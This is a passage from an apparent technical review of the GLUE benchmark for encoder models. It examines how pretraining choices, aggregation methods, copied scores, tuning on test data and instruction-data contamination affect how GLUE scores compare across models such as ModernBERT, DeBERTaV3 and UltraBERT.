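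Shtopko and colleagues attribute that weakness to replaced-token detection, the method Microsoft used to train DeBERTaV3. In that training, the model's last layer only has to predict whether each word was replaced, so it can discard everything else, including which word it was. In masked language modelling, the model has to predict the missing word, so the last layer must keep more of the content needed to represent the whole text as a vector.

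Shtopko and colleagues cite a French comparison of two encoders trained on the same text. The one trained by replaced-token detection averaged 31.2 on the French version of MTEB, compared with 51.7 for the one trained by masked language modelling. Some researchers blame DeBERTa's architecture instead, but Shtopko and colleagues reply that DeBERTa models trained by masked language modelling don't have this problem.

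The scores with one vector per token complicate the explanation. DeBERTaV3 trails BERT by only 1.9 points when the system matches each query token with the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarities. If DeBERTaV3's last layer had permanently lost the identity of words, this matching should work badly too. Fine-tuning apparently recovers much of what the model needs when it doesn't have to compress a whole text into one vector. Warner and colleagues also trained these versions to imitate a stronger search model, which may have helped.

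### Choosing a training method by its GLUE score

Researchers use GLUE to design encoders as well as to compare finished ones. The *NeoBERT* team, for example, trained ten successive versions of their model and judged each change by its effect on the GLUE score. They dropped a new tokenizer that lowered the score by 2.1%. They kept a higher masking rate (20% of words instead of 15%), although it lowered the score by 0.7%, because they expected it to help with longer training.

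Park and colleagues' experiments show how GLUE can mislead on exactly this choice. They trained 150M encoders with different shares of the words hidden:

| Words hidden | 6% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| BEIR | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 45.0 |

Every increase lowered the GLUE score and raised the BEIR score. A team that relied on GLUE would choose 6%, the worst of the four for search. The differences between neighbouring columns are small enough to be noise, but the trend is consistent. Park and colleagues also found that 50% was best for search in models with 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

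Models learn more slowly when fewer words are hidden, so the team trained the model with 6% of words hidden on 5 trillion tokens and the model with 50% hidden on 1 trillion. Both models' scores had levelled off, so stopping one too early is unlikely to explain the trade-off.

The team looked for the cause in the vectors. Models trained with more hidden words spread their vectors over more dimensions, which may help keep different texts apart. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the team forced the 6% model to spread its vectors more widely, its BEIR score improved less than it did with 50% masking, and its GLUE score fell.

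A second experiment produced a loss that GLUE didn't register at all. Park and colleagues shrank their 1.3B encoder to 380 million parameters and trained the small model to imitate the large one. They compared it with a 380M model trained from scratch:

| Words hidden | Training | GLUE | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | From scratch | 90.2 | 46.0 |
| 15% | Imitation | 90.8 | 46.0 |
| 50% | From scratch | 89.6 | 47.2 |
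| 50% | Imitation | 89.6 | 46.5 |

Imitation raised GLUE scores when 15% of words were hidden, and it did not lower scores on BEIR, a search benchmark. With 50% hidden, GLUE scores did not change but BEIR scores fell by 0.7 points.

Shtopko and colleagues found a similar trade-off when training EdgeCoder. They combined replaced-token detection with a second task, in which the model reconstructs a word from the vectors of two tokens on either side of it. Giving the second task more weight raised MTEB scores and lowered GLUE scores. They settled on a weight of 0.003, which kept most of the GLUE advantage and matched the MTEB score of an Ettin encoder of the same size.

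Both teams could avoid at least part of the trade-off. Park and colleagues trained a model on a mix of texts with 5% and 50% of the words hidden, and gave it a separate output layer for each masking rate. The 150M-parameter model scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, about as good on each as the best model trained with a single masking rate. They had to measure performance on both benchmarks to find this method.

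### How one task can move the average

The clearest example of a training method that suits one GLUE task comes from CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is acceptable English. Park and colleagues trained a 150M-parameter encoder with 50% masking, then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens with replaced-token detection.

| | CoLA | Mean of the other seven tasks | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
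| Before | 61.6 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| After | 71.5 | 91.7 | 89.2 |
| Contribution to the gain | 1.24 | 0.44 | 1.68 |

The full average combines the other two columns. It is (7 × 91.2 + 61.6)/8, or 87.5, before the extra training and (7 × 91.7 + 71.5)/8, or 89.2, after it. CoLA accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The model's average rises from below those of ModernBERT-base (88.4) and the 150M Ettin encoder (88.9) to above both, although the other seven tasks improved by only half a point on average.

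CoLA and replaced-token detection require nearly the same judgement. Suppose the original text is "She has eaten the bread" and the program that makes the replacements changes "eaten" to "ate". The encoder must detect that "ate" doesn't fit. In CoLA, it must classify "She has ate the bread" as acceptable or unacceptable, which depends on detecting the same error. Replaced-token detection gives the encoder billions of such exercises before it is trained on CoLA's 8,551 labelled sentences.

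Park and colleagues conclude that CoLA reflects the form of the pretraining task rather than the general quality of an encoder, and they exclude it from their comparison of the two training methods. The experiment has no control model trained for 100 billion more tokens with masked language modelling. But their masked models had stopped improving by this stage, and a 9.9-point rise is about four times the sampling error of a typical CoLA comparison.

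The higher score reflects a real ability that someone building a grammar checker might value, but it can mislead other users. DeBERTaV3's largest lead over ModernBERT is also on CoLA, 69.2 to 65.1, yet DeBERTaV3 does very badly at search.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

CoLA can move the average this much because models differ more on it than on any other task. The GLUE score gives every task the same weight, but a task on which all models score alike hardly affects their order. These are the lowest and highest scores among the same eight encoders of up to 200 million parameters:

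| Task | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.0 | 66.9 | 16.9 |
| RTE | 78.2 | 91.0 | 12.8 |
| MRPC | 88.0 | 93.6 | 5.6 |
| MNLI | 85.4 | 90.0 | 4.6 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 93.1 | 3.7 |
| QQP | 88.8 | 92.4 | 3.6 |
| SST-2 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 3.3 |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 94.5 | 3.1 |

CoLA and RTE, the two noisiest tasks, account for 55% of the total range. NomicBERT leads BERT-base by 0.6 points on the average of the other seven tasks, but it scores 50.0 on CoLA against BERT-base's 59.0, which puts it about 0.6 points behind on the overall average.

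Part of CoLA's influence on the average comes from its metric, Matthews correlation, which magnifies differences in accuracy on the task by a factor of about 2.4. The same accuracy improvement therefore counts more than twice as much on CoLA as on SST-2. If papers scored CoLA by accuracy, ModernBERT would trail DeBERTaV3 on the task by about 1.7 points instead of 4.1, and its lead on the eight-task average would grow from 0.2 to 0.5. STS-B adds a third metric, a correlation coefficient, and a score of 0.918 enters the average as 91.8 even though it isn't a percentage of correct answers.

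No neutral set of weights is available to replace GLUE's equal ones. SuperGLUE also weights its tasks equally, and its paper explains that this was the simple choice without "a fair criterion" for weighting them.

### Other means and voting rules

Some researchers have proposed replacing the ordinary average with the geometric mean (the T-th root of the product of T scores) or the harmonic mean (T divided by the sum of 1/score). Dehghani and colleagues suggest the geometric mean to stop tasks with more headroom from dominating, but on GLUE it would give those tasks more weight. A one-point gain on a task with score s raises the geometric mean in proportion to 1/s and the harmonic mean in proportion to 1/s². A point on CoLA at 65 would therefore count 1.4 times as much as a point on a task at 92 under the geometric mean, and twice as much under the harmonic mean.

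Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, applied both means to the GLUE leaderboard of May 2021. They report that people rose from 16th place to first, but their own figures suggest that this rise is an error. If it were correct, it would undermine the claim that models had passed the human baseline.

DeBERTa, the top system, had an ordinary average of 90.8. The task scores in Shavrina and Malykh's table imply that it averaged 94 on RTE and WNLI, which the table leaves out. With MNLI's two parts counted separately, DeBERTa's ten scores have a geometric mean of about 90.5, but the paper gives 86.25. An eleventh score of about 53 would explain the difference. That score was probably DeBERTa's result on GLUE's diagnostic set, because the paper describes GLUE as having 11 tasks. The diagnostic set doesn't count toward the official score. The human figure, 86.91, matches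 the geometric mean of people's ten ordinary scores, without a diagnostic result. When both means use only those ten scores, DeBERTa leads people by 3.6 points.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, also tried the geometric mean, on 30 GLUE systems, and it left the top seven in the same order. Their main proposal was to treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. They tested several ways of counting the votes:

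- **Plurality** counts the tasks on which a system comes first.
- **Borda** gives a system one point for every rival it beats on each task.
- **Copeland** compares systems two at a time, and subtracts the rivals that beat a system on most tasks from those that it beats.

Most rules chose the same winner as the ordinary average, but two chose a different one. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places, to second under plurality, because people had the best score on several tasks, including RTE and MNLI. Plurality counts only first places, so the human baseline wasn't penalized for its poor score on QQP, where the workers couldn't learn the labelling conventions.

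Studies differ on how much voting changes the whole ranking. Rofin and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the full rankings. Borda's ranking had a tau of 0.41 with the ranking by average score, and Copeland's had 0.23. *What are the best systems?* (2022), which also combines rankings instead of scores, reports correlations of 0.80 or more on GLUE and two other benchmarks. Its rankings also changed less than the average's when tasks were added or removed.

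One drawback of voting is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the comparison, which never happens with an ordinary average. Rofin and colleagues added GLUE systems one at a time and counted how often a new system reversed the order of two already included. This happened about eight times per trial under the Borda rule and three under the Copeland rule.

This problem has no complete solution. Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, proves that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that adding a candidate doesn't change the order of the others. According to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Zhang and Hardt used the theorem in 2024 to show a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary average, which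 uses the scores themselves, but averaging requires assuming that a point is worth the same on every task.

For close models, the choice of method can decide the result. On the same eight scores, ModernBERT-base and DeBERTaV3-base compare as follows:

| Method | ModernBERT-base | DeBERTaV3-base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 88.45 | 88.25 |
| Geometric mean | 87.90 | 87.85 |
| Harmonic mean | 87.25 | 87.41 |
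| Tasks won | 4 | 4 |

All these methods rank models only by how well they do the tasks. Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on GLUE, six encoders and a version of GPT-2, and ranked them on a combination of performance, computation required and social bias. DeBERTa-base had the highest average GLUE score, but models that were smaller or needed less computation, such as DistilBERT and ALBERT, came first when performance had a weight of 0.4 and the other two criteria had 0.3 each.

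### The dispute over "general" understanding

The G in GLUE stands for "General", and critics dispute that claim. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 position paper, argues that a limited collection of datasets can't stand in for general ability, and that using one to measure progress toward such ability hides what it leaves out. This objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users take it to measure, so more accurate labels or larger test sets wouldn't answer it.

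GLUE's designers stated a narrower aim, to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another. "General" here means not tied to a single task or dataset. GLUE meets that aim better than the single-task tests it replaced, because a model has to handle grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and inference. The name still suggests a broader aim, and Dehghani and colleagues say GLUE is "pitched" as a test of general language understanding.

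The results for DeBERTaV3 contradict the broader claim that GLUE measures general ability. The model ranks near the top on GLUE but is by far the worst of its group at search and at most of what MTEB tests.

Warner and colleagues make a more modest claim, that GLUE gives a good impression of how a model performs on common classification tasks. The RewardBench results mostly support this claim. The results on marking names support it much more weakly, if those count as classification. The claim also depends on fine-tuning the whole encoder. On MTEB's classification tasks, which use an encoder's vectors without fine-tuning it, DeBERTaV3 scores 45.9 and BERT-base scores 60.6, although DeBERTaV3 scores higher on GLUE.

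## Whether GLUE scores from different papers can be compared

The main argument for keeping GLUE is comparability. A researcher can fine-tune a new encoder and compare its scores with those published for earlier models. This works only if the papers measured their scores in the same way. Teams that follow nearly the same procedure get averages within a few tenths of a point of each other, but procedures across the literature differ enough to move a single model's score by several points.

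### Where the scores in a table come from

Park and colleagues compare 17 encoders on GLUE in their October 2026 paper on UltraBERT. They fine-tuned four of them, the two UltraBERT models and the two LFM2.5 encoders, and copied the other 13 sets of scores from earlier papers. Most of the copied scores come from the paper that introduced the model, but BERT's come from the 2023 paper on MosaicBERT, a later encoder. Warner and colleagues had built their ModernBERT table the same way, with two models of their own and ten sets of scores from six other papers.

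Some scores have been copied through several papers. For example, Shtopko and colleagues copied DeBERTaV3-base's 88.1 from the ModernBERT paper in November 2026, when the score was already three years old.

Copying scores saves a great deal of computing. Park and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings with four seeds each on each of the four small tasks, and 18 combinations on each of the four large tasks. That makes 936 fine-tuning runs for one encoder. Doing the same for the 13 models whose scores they copied would have taken more than 12,000 further runs.

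### Two scores for BERT-base

In 2018, Devlin and colleagues reported an average of 79.6 for BERT-base, from test data scored by the GLUE server. Recent tables give the same pretrained model 84.7. The 2018 average counts the two parts of MNLI separately, and weighting eight tasks equally turns it into 79.1. That leaves 5.6 points to explain:

| Task | 2018, test data | Recent tables, development data | Contribution to the difference |
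|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 71.2 | 91.4 | 2.5 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| CoLA | 52.1 | 59.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the other five | 88.7 | 89.8 | 0.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 84.7 | 5.6 |

The QQP difference comes mostly from the metric and the mix of labels, as it does for BERT-large. Both RTE figures are accuracies, so the RTE difference must come from either the data or the fine-tuning.

Results for BERT-large suggest that differences in fine-tuning explain why scores vary between papers. In recent tables, the model scores 83.8 on RTE's development set, well above the 77.3 that Dodge and colleagues got with their best random seed.

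The most likely reason is MNLI initialisation, which means starting RTE, MRPC and STS-B from an MNLI-tuned model. RTE is nearly the same task as MNLI but has less than a hundredth as many training examples, so it has the most to gain. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, fine-tuned BERT-base on RTE directly from its pretrained state. Even with the best of 30 settings, chosen by score on the test data, the model averaged only 69.6, 8.6 points below the figure in recent tables. Part of that gap may come from their resampled training sets, which contain fewer distinct examples than the official one.

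Their results also suggest that the copied scores of BERT and RoBERTa do not come from the same procedure. The table shows how far RoBERTa-base leads BERT-base on three tasks:

| Task | Copied scores | Both models fine-tuned alike by Fregonara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| MRPC | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| CoLA | 4.6 | 4.9 |

(The last CoLA figure is a difference in accuracy converted to Matthews correlation.) The two columns agree on CoLA, for which nobody uses an MNLI start, but disagree on RTE and MRPC, for which many researchers do. One would expect this pattern if BERT's copied scores came from an MNLI start and RoBERTa's did not, but it could also arise if both did and BERT gained more. In the first case, the published averages, 86.4 and 84.7, understate RoBERTa's lead by about a point.

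### Other choices that change a score

Papers also differ in the metrics they use. If a model makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, then

F1 = 1 − error rate / (2 × share of positive examples)

Reporting F1 instead of accuracy lowers a QQP score and raises an MRPC score. Each percentage point of error lowers F1 by 1.35 points on QQP, where 37% of pairs are duplicates, but by only 0.74 points on MRPC, where 68% are paraphrases.

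The following effects are rough estimates for an encoder of about BERT-base's size:

| Choice | What papers do | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI | Include it or leave it out | Including it lowers 84.7 to 82.5 if the model scores 65.1 on WNLI |
| Metric for QQP | Accuracy or F1 | F1 lowers the average by about 0.35 |
| Metric for MRPC | Accuracy, or the mean of accuracy and F1 | The mean raises the average by about 0.15 |
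| Starting point for RTE | Pretrained model or MNLI model | An MNLI start adds about 1 point for BERT-base |
| Run reported for RTE | Average run or best of 48 | The best run adds almost 0.3 if runs vary by one point |

Leaderboard scores also differ from those in encoder papers because many leaderboard entries were ensembles, while encoder papers normally report single models. An ensemble combines the predictions of several fine-tuned models, which usually makes it more accurate than any one of them.

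Three recent encoder papers show how similar current procedures have become, at least on RTE:

| | ModernBERT | EdgeCoder | UltraBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of settings | 48 | 40 | 54 with each of four seeds |
| Score reported | Best | Best, from one seed | Median of the four seeds' best scores |
| Starting point | MNLI model | MNLI model blended with the pretrained one | MNLI model |

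Trying more combinations does little by itself to raise a score. If all settings were equally good and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 216 runs would beat the best of 40 by about 0.6 points on one task, or less than 0.1 on the GLUE score. Taking the median over four seeds, as Park and colleagues do, removes this advantage. A sweep can make a larger difference if it includes a good setting that another team never tried.

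EdgeCoder's developers also use different metrics from the UltraBERT team for two tasks. Shtopko and colleagues use Spearman correlation for STS-B and the mean of accuracy and F1 for MRPC. The MRPC choice changes the average by perhaps 0.15 points, too little to matter beside EdgeCoder's 2.5-point lead over the 32M Ettin encoder. It would matter when comparing ModernBERT with DeBERTaV3, whose averages differ by only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

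### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

Park and colleagues' repeat evaluation of two Ettin encoders is the best evidence that researchers can safely copy scores from other papers. The smaller model averaged 88.8, against 88.9 in the original paper, and the larger one averaged 90.6, against 90.8. The larger model's score changed by at most 0.5 on every task except RTE.

Even these small differences affect the closest comparisons. The 380M UltraBERT scores 91.0, which is 0.2 points above the larger Ettin encoder's published score and 0.4 points above its repeated score. Park and colleagues put the published score in their main table, which makes their own model's lead look smaller. Both leads are small enough to be sampling error.

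The agreement is also easy to explain, because Park and colleagues modelled their procedure on ModernBERT's, and Weller and colleagues had used ModernBERT's evaluation setup. It shows that a second team can repeat this procedure and get nearly the same average, but not that the procedure gives the same results as the different procedures used to produce the copied scores of BERT, RoBERTa or NomicBERT.

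Other attempts went less well. The developers of the Granite encoders got a lower average for ModernBERT-base than its own paper reports. Warner and colleagues ran their own hyperparameter sweep for GTE-en-MLM, an encoder for long texts, because its developers did not explicitly mention one. They wanted "values comparable to other models" but got inconsistent results. To avoid understating GTE's abilities, they printed its published averages instead, 85.6 for the base model and 87.6 for the large one.

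GTE's published task scores may use different metrics from the other rows. The base model scores 88.8 on QQP, while the other seven encoders in its size group score between 91.4 and 92.4. If 88.8 is an F1 score, the formula above puts the model's accuracy at about 91.7, which is within the others' range. Its MRPC score of 92.1, if also F1, would correspond to an accuracy of about 89.3. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the average would hardly change, but the spread of QQP scores among the eight encoders would shrink from 3.6 points to 1.0. In that case, a reader who looked only at the published QQP scores would wrongly conclude that GTE is unusually bad at recognising duplicate questions.

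*A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (Jiang, Dang and Tong, 2023) collects results from papers on faster language models. More than half of the results appeared in at least two papers, but Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the later teams had reproduced the numbers or reused them. They also found conflicting numbers on almost every task. For BERT-base on QQP, one paper reports 87.3 and another 89.6, and the review lists both as F1 scores.

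The second number is probably an accuracy, because the same table gives RoBERTa-base 91.9, which Park and colleagues list as that model's accuracy on QQP. An accuracy of 89.6 corresponds to an F1 of about 86, so the two papers would still disagree, but by less, and the one with the lower number would have the better result. The review also labels a BERT score of 71.2 as accuracy, but that number matches BERT-base's F1 on the 2018 test set. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from mislabelled metrics, which researchers could prevent by naming the metric and the data next to each copied number.

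Jiang and colleagues recommended that authors state which results they reused and which they reproduced. Park, Warner, Shtopko and their colleagues all do so, which lets readers trace problems like those above.

### Choosing settings on the data used for reporting

Most encoder papers choose their settings on GLUE's development sets and then report scores on the same data. Textbooks forbid this because the chosen settings may suit those particular examples by chance. Fregonara and colleagues measured how much the practice inflates scores and whether it changes which model scores best.

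They used three GLUE tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA) and eight pretrained models with between 12 and 142 million parameters. For each task, they pooled the training and development examples and drew new training, validation and test sets from the pool. They then fine-tuned a model with 30 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, warm-up (how gradually the learning rate rises at the start), number of passes and seed, and scored every result on both the validation set and the test set. The inflation is

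(test score of the run that is best on the test set) − (test score of the run that is best on the validation set)

Both runs come from the same 30, so only the rule for choosing them differs. Fregonara and colleagues repeated this 30 times for each model and task, which meant fine-tuning 21,600 models for GLUE alone. They scored all three tasks by accuracy.

| | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
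| Average inflation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Range across the eight models | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Models that overtake a rival if only they use the test set for tuning | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Models that overtake a rival if all models do | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gain of 0.6 points in accuracy on CoLA corresponds to about 1.5 points of Matthews correlation. Together, the gains on the three tasks would therefore add nearly 0.6 points to an eight-task GLUE score, more than twice ModernBERT's lead over DeBERTaV3. This estimate is rough because the resampled test sets differ from GLUE's official development sets.

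Models can rank differently on a GLUE task if their settings aren't all chosen the same way. On RTE, when all settings are chosen on validation data, BERT-base averages 67.9, behind XLNet at 68.5 and ALBERT at 68.4. Choosing only BERT's settings on the test set raises its average to 69.6, ahead of both. When the settings for all three are chosen on the test set, XLNet scores 70.5 and ALBERT 70.0, and BERT is again behind them.

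When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking of the eight models on RTE stayed the same. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacently ranked models swapped places on each task. The two that swapped on MRPC had been only 0.3 points apart, while scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The best model stayed the same on all three tasks.

These rankings use averages over 30 runs, which papers rarely have. Within a single run, tuning all models on the test set instead of the validation set reordered an average of 2.5 of the 28 pairs of models on RTE. Two runs that both used validation data disagreed on an average of 5.2 pairs. For a paper with one result per model, random variation can therefore change the ranking more than the choice of tuning data does, provided that all models are tuned on the same set.

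Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can reasonably compare models tuned in this way with one another if they disclose what they did. This supports much current GLUE practice, because ModernBERT, Ettin, EdgeCoder and UltraBERT all have scores from sweeps on the development sets. It offers less support for comparing ModernBERT's best-of-sweep scores with DeBERTaV3's five-run averages, because that comparison is closer to the one-sided case in which rankings often changed.

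The experiment also gave every model the same number of random settings, but separate papers do not. Fregonara and colleagues caution that choosing each new setting based on earlier results, as in tuning by hand, could inflate scores more than random search does. They did not test the larger GLUE tasks, where the inflation should be smaller because the development sets have many more examples.

They also list BERT among the models whose developers tuned on the data they reported, but BERT's main GLUE results came from the test server.

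### The claim that models overfit GLUE

Selection happens across papers as well as within them. Researchers have used the same GLUE examples since 2018, and they keep and publish the designs that score well on them. Over time, the field could collect methods that suit these examples rather than the tasks in general. Older and newer scores would then not be comparable, because newer models would have benefited from more of this selection.

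Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that rising GLUE scores gave an illusion of steady progress while performance on other data stagnated. They say that once researchers tune models directly against a fixed benchmark, the models are free to "overfit the idiosyncrasies of the benchmark's finite sample". They use GLUE as a warning in a wider argument that one fixed answer per question is a poor way to evaluate large language models.

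For support they cite studies of annotation artefacts and altered test sets such as AdvGLUE. They also ran an experiment of their own on MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2. They prompted 17 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude, with the original examples and with three kinds of reworded example: paraphrases, small changes of wording, and rewrites intended to confuse a classifier. Then they computed

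robustness ratio = mean accuracy on the three reworded sets / accuracy on the original set

When Claude gave a single answer by always choosing the most likely next word, its average accuracy on the reworded examples was 0.79 to 0.82 times its accuracy on the originals. With a majority vote over ten randomly sampled answers, the ratio was 0.85 to 0.91. At a ratio of 0.8, a model with 90% accuracy on the original examples would average 72% on the reworded ones.

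This experiment doesn't measure overfitting to a finite sample, because rewording changes the kind of text as well as the particular examples, and the third kind of rewrite is deliberately harder. A model that had never seen GLUE could lose accuracy on such text too. The experiment also used prompted language models, not fine-tuned encoders, so it doesn't show whether the encoders in GLUE tables have adapted to the development sets.

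Researchers could test directly whether the field has overfitted GLUE by collecting new examples with the original method and checking whether newer models' scores fall more than older models' scores. Researchers have done this for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As Fregonara and colleagues recount, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones. The researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. The models' ranking stayed much the same, which is evidence that years of reuse had not mainly rewarded models for fitting the old test images.

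Those results make severe overfitting of GLUE less likely but can't rule it out, because RTE has only 277 development pairs, while the image test sets have thousands of pictures. The resampling experiment can't rule it out either, because it measures the effect of one team choosing among 30 settings, not the effect of thousands of design decisions over eight years.

The studies Joshi and colleagues cite do establish a fault, but it is different from overfitting to particular examples. A model that relies on word overlap would do just as well on a fresh sample of MNLI, because the new sample would contain the same pattern. Its score would be a poor measure of language understanding, but it could still be compared with other MNLI scores. Overfitting would make scores less comparable, but the evidence for it on GLUE is weak.

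### Instruction data in pretraining

Pretraining data that includes GLUE tasks can also make scores less comparable. BERT was first trained on labelled GLUE examples during fine-tuning. Some newer encoders are also trained on instruction data, which consists of tasks written out in words with their answers. Ettin's training data includes FLAN, a large collection of such tasks. Park and colleagues took the idea from Ettin and included 19 billion tokens of FLAN, which their models were trained on 2.3 times on average. FLAN makes up 2.2% of UltraBERT's training tokens.

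FLAN very probably contains training examples from GLUE tasks, because it converts hundreds of public language datasets into instructions and GLUE's were among the most widely used. An inference example might appear as a premise, a hypothesis, the question "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" and the answer "Yes". Whenever the training program hides the word "Yes", the encoder has to solve the task to restore it, so it gets some practice at inference before fine-tuning.

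If FLAN contains only GLUE training examples, no answers leak, because every model later sees the same examples in fine-tuning. The encoder could still gain an advantage on small tasks, much as it does when fine-tuning starts from an MNLI model. A researcher who compared it with BERT might then credit its architecture with a gain that came from labelled data. Development examples would be a more serious problem, since the model could have memorised some of the answers. Park and colleagues list how many tokens came from FLAN but do not describe a check for GLUE examples.

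The available scores show little sign that training on FLAN has a large effect. Warner and colleagues mention web pages, code and scientific papers among ModernBERT's sources, but no instruction data. ModernBERT-base scores 87.4 on RTE, and the Ettin encoder of the same size, which did train on FLAN, scores 87.7. UltraBERT scores 91.0, and RTE accounts for about 0.4 points of its 0.6-point lead over Ettin in average GLUE score. But both models trained on FLAN, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

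Park and colleagues also changed the proportions of their data sources during pretraining, which barely affected scores after fine-tuning. They suspect that the proportions mainly influence how a model behaves without fine-tuning. This is somewhat reassuring, but they do not report a version without FLAN. The clearest test would be to train two encoders that differ only in whether their data includes FLAN, and to search FLAN for the development sentences.

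None of this affects the comparisons within Park and colleagues' experiments, such as the one between masking rates. All the encoders in those experiments learned from the same mixture, so any help from FLAN was available to all of them.

### What a gap between two models can be attributed to

Even when two GLUE scores are comparable, a reader can't tell from them why one model scored higher. ModernBERT-base and DeBERTaV3-base differ in architecture, training data, pretraining task and size (149 million parameters against 184 million). Warner and colleagues compared the finished models, so their GLUE table doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores.

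In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) trained encoders of both designs on the same French data, which removed training data as a difference between them. According to Shtopko and colleagues, the DeBERTaV3-style encoder was the best of the models compared at classification, marking names and answering questions. Park and colleagues cite the study as evidence that encoders trained by replaced-token detection remain stronger at classification than newer ones trained by masked language modelling.

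ModernBERT has a slightly higher published GLUE average, but the older design did better when both were trained on the same data. ModernBERT's GLUE score is therefore not evidence that its architecture is better for classification. Its training data may have made up for a weaker design, or the small lead may be due to chance variation in fine-tuning and sampling. The French study can't show which explanation is true for GLUE because it used different test sets.

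Even when DeBERTaV3 and another encoder are trained on the same data, a difference in their scores could come from the architecture or the pretraining task, because the two models differ in both. The same problem underlies the dispute over why DeBERTaV3 is poor at search. Separating the two effects would require training four encoders on the same data, one for each combination of the two architectures and two pretraining tasks.

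Whether scores copied from different papers are adequate depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing between two released encoders needs to know only that the gap between them is real, not what caused it. Copied scores can often show this when the gap is two points or more and the procedures match. A researcher deciding which architecture to build on needs scores from models that differ only in architecture, and copied scores almost never meet that condition.

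## Why encoder papers still report GLUE

Developers of new encoders know GLUE's main faults, and some list them in the same papers that report a GLUE score. They still report the score mainly because nearly every earlier encoder has one. Testing a single model on GLUE also takes little compute, and reviewers probably expect the result. Newer benchmarks either measure something else or lack a long record of scores from earlier encoders.

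### How common the practice is

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues reviewed the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed ways to improve pretrained language models and found that all of them used GLUE.

Encoder developers have mostly continued to report GLUE. In the table below, mmBERT is a multilingual model that covers more than 1,800 languages, and EuroBERT is one that focuses on European languages. XTREME is a set of tests that measure how well a model transfers what it learns in one language to others.

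| Encoder | Year | Reports GLUE | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 2024 | Yes | Search in short and long documents, code search, speed, memory |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | Yes | MTEB, word prediction in long texts, speed |
| Ettin | 2025 | Yes | Search |
| mmBERT | 2025 | Yes | MTEB, XTREME |
| EuroBERT | 2025 | No | Multilingual classification and search, code, mathematics |
| MaBERT | 2026 | Yes | Training time, speed, memory |
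| UltraBERT | 2026 | Yes | Question answering, entity recognition, RewardBench, four search benchmarks |
| EdgeCoder | 2026 | Yes | MTEB, XTREME, speed |

EuroBERT does not report GLUE, which may be because an English benchmark covers only a small part of what the model is for. But mmBERT reports GLUE even though its model covers far more languages.

Liquid AI's two LFM2.5 encoders may be another exception. Park and colleagues took GLUE scores from earlier papers wherever they could, but had to fine-tune these two models themselves. Even when a developer leaves GLUE out, a rival may report scores for its model.

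### Comparability as the stated reason

Warner and colleagues concede that the best models, such as large language models, are often thought to have saturated GLUE. They still evaluate ModernBERT on it because it "remains one of the most commonly used evaluation suites" for smaller encoders. *NeoBERT* acknowledges that the community has long recognised GLUE's limitations, but reports the score because the benchmark is widely used and makes comparison with existing encoders easier.

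The same paper later objects that four of GLUE's nine datasets are entailment tasks, that models outscored people long ago, and that small datasets and sometimes ambiguous labels make GLUE "prone to overfitting". The complaints about size and labels are well founded, but the evidence that models have overfitted GLUE's particular examples is weak. The paper still reports GLUE, evidently because a flawed common measure seemed better than none.

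Old encoders matter in these comparisons because people still use them. *NeoBERT* reports more than 110 million combined Hugging Face downloads of BERT and RoBERTa. Someone deciding whether to replace BERT with a new model needs scores for both models on the same benchmark.

Published GLUE scores also let readers make comparisons that a paper leaves out. Park and colleagues describe UltraBERT as the first encoder to reach the state of the art in both classification and search, and cite its GLUE score of 91.0. Their main table omits encoders trained by replaced-token detection because, they say, such models do badly at search. One such model, DeBERTaV3-large, has a published score of 91.4, so UltraBERT does not have the highest GLUE score, although the 0.4-point gap is small enough to be chance. In an appendix, Park and colleagues average GLUE with four other classification benchmarks, and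 UltraBERT leads DeBERTaV3-large by 78.5 to 78.1.

The long record of GLUE scores is also easy to misuse. *NeoBERT* labels the scores in its GLUE table as development scores, but the BERT rows come from the 2018 test results. NeoBERT's 89.0 is 6.9 points above BERT-large in that table. The lead is only 3.8 points when measured against 85.2, the development score that other recent papers give for BERT-large.

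### Choosing between designs

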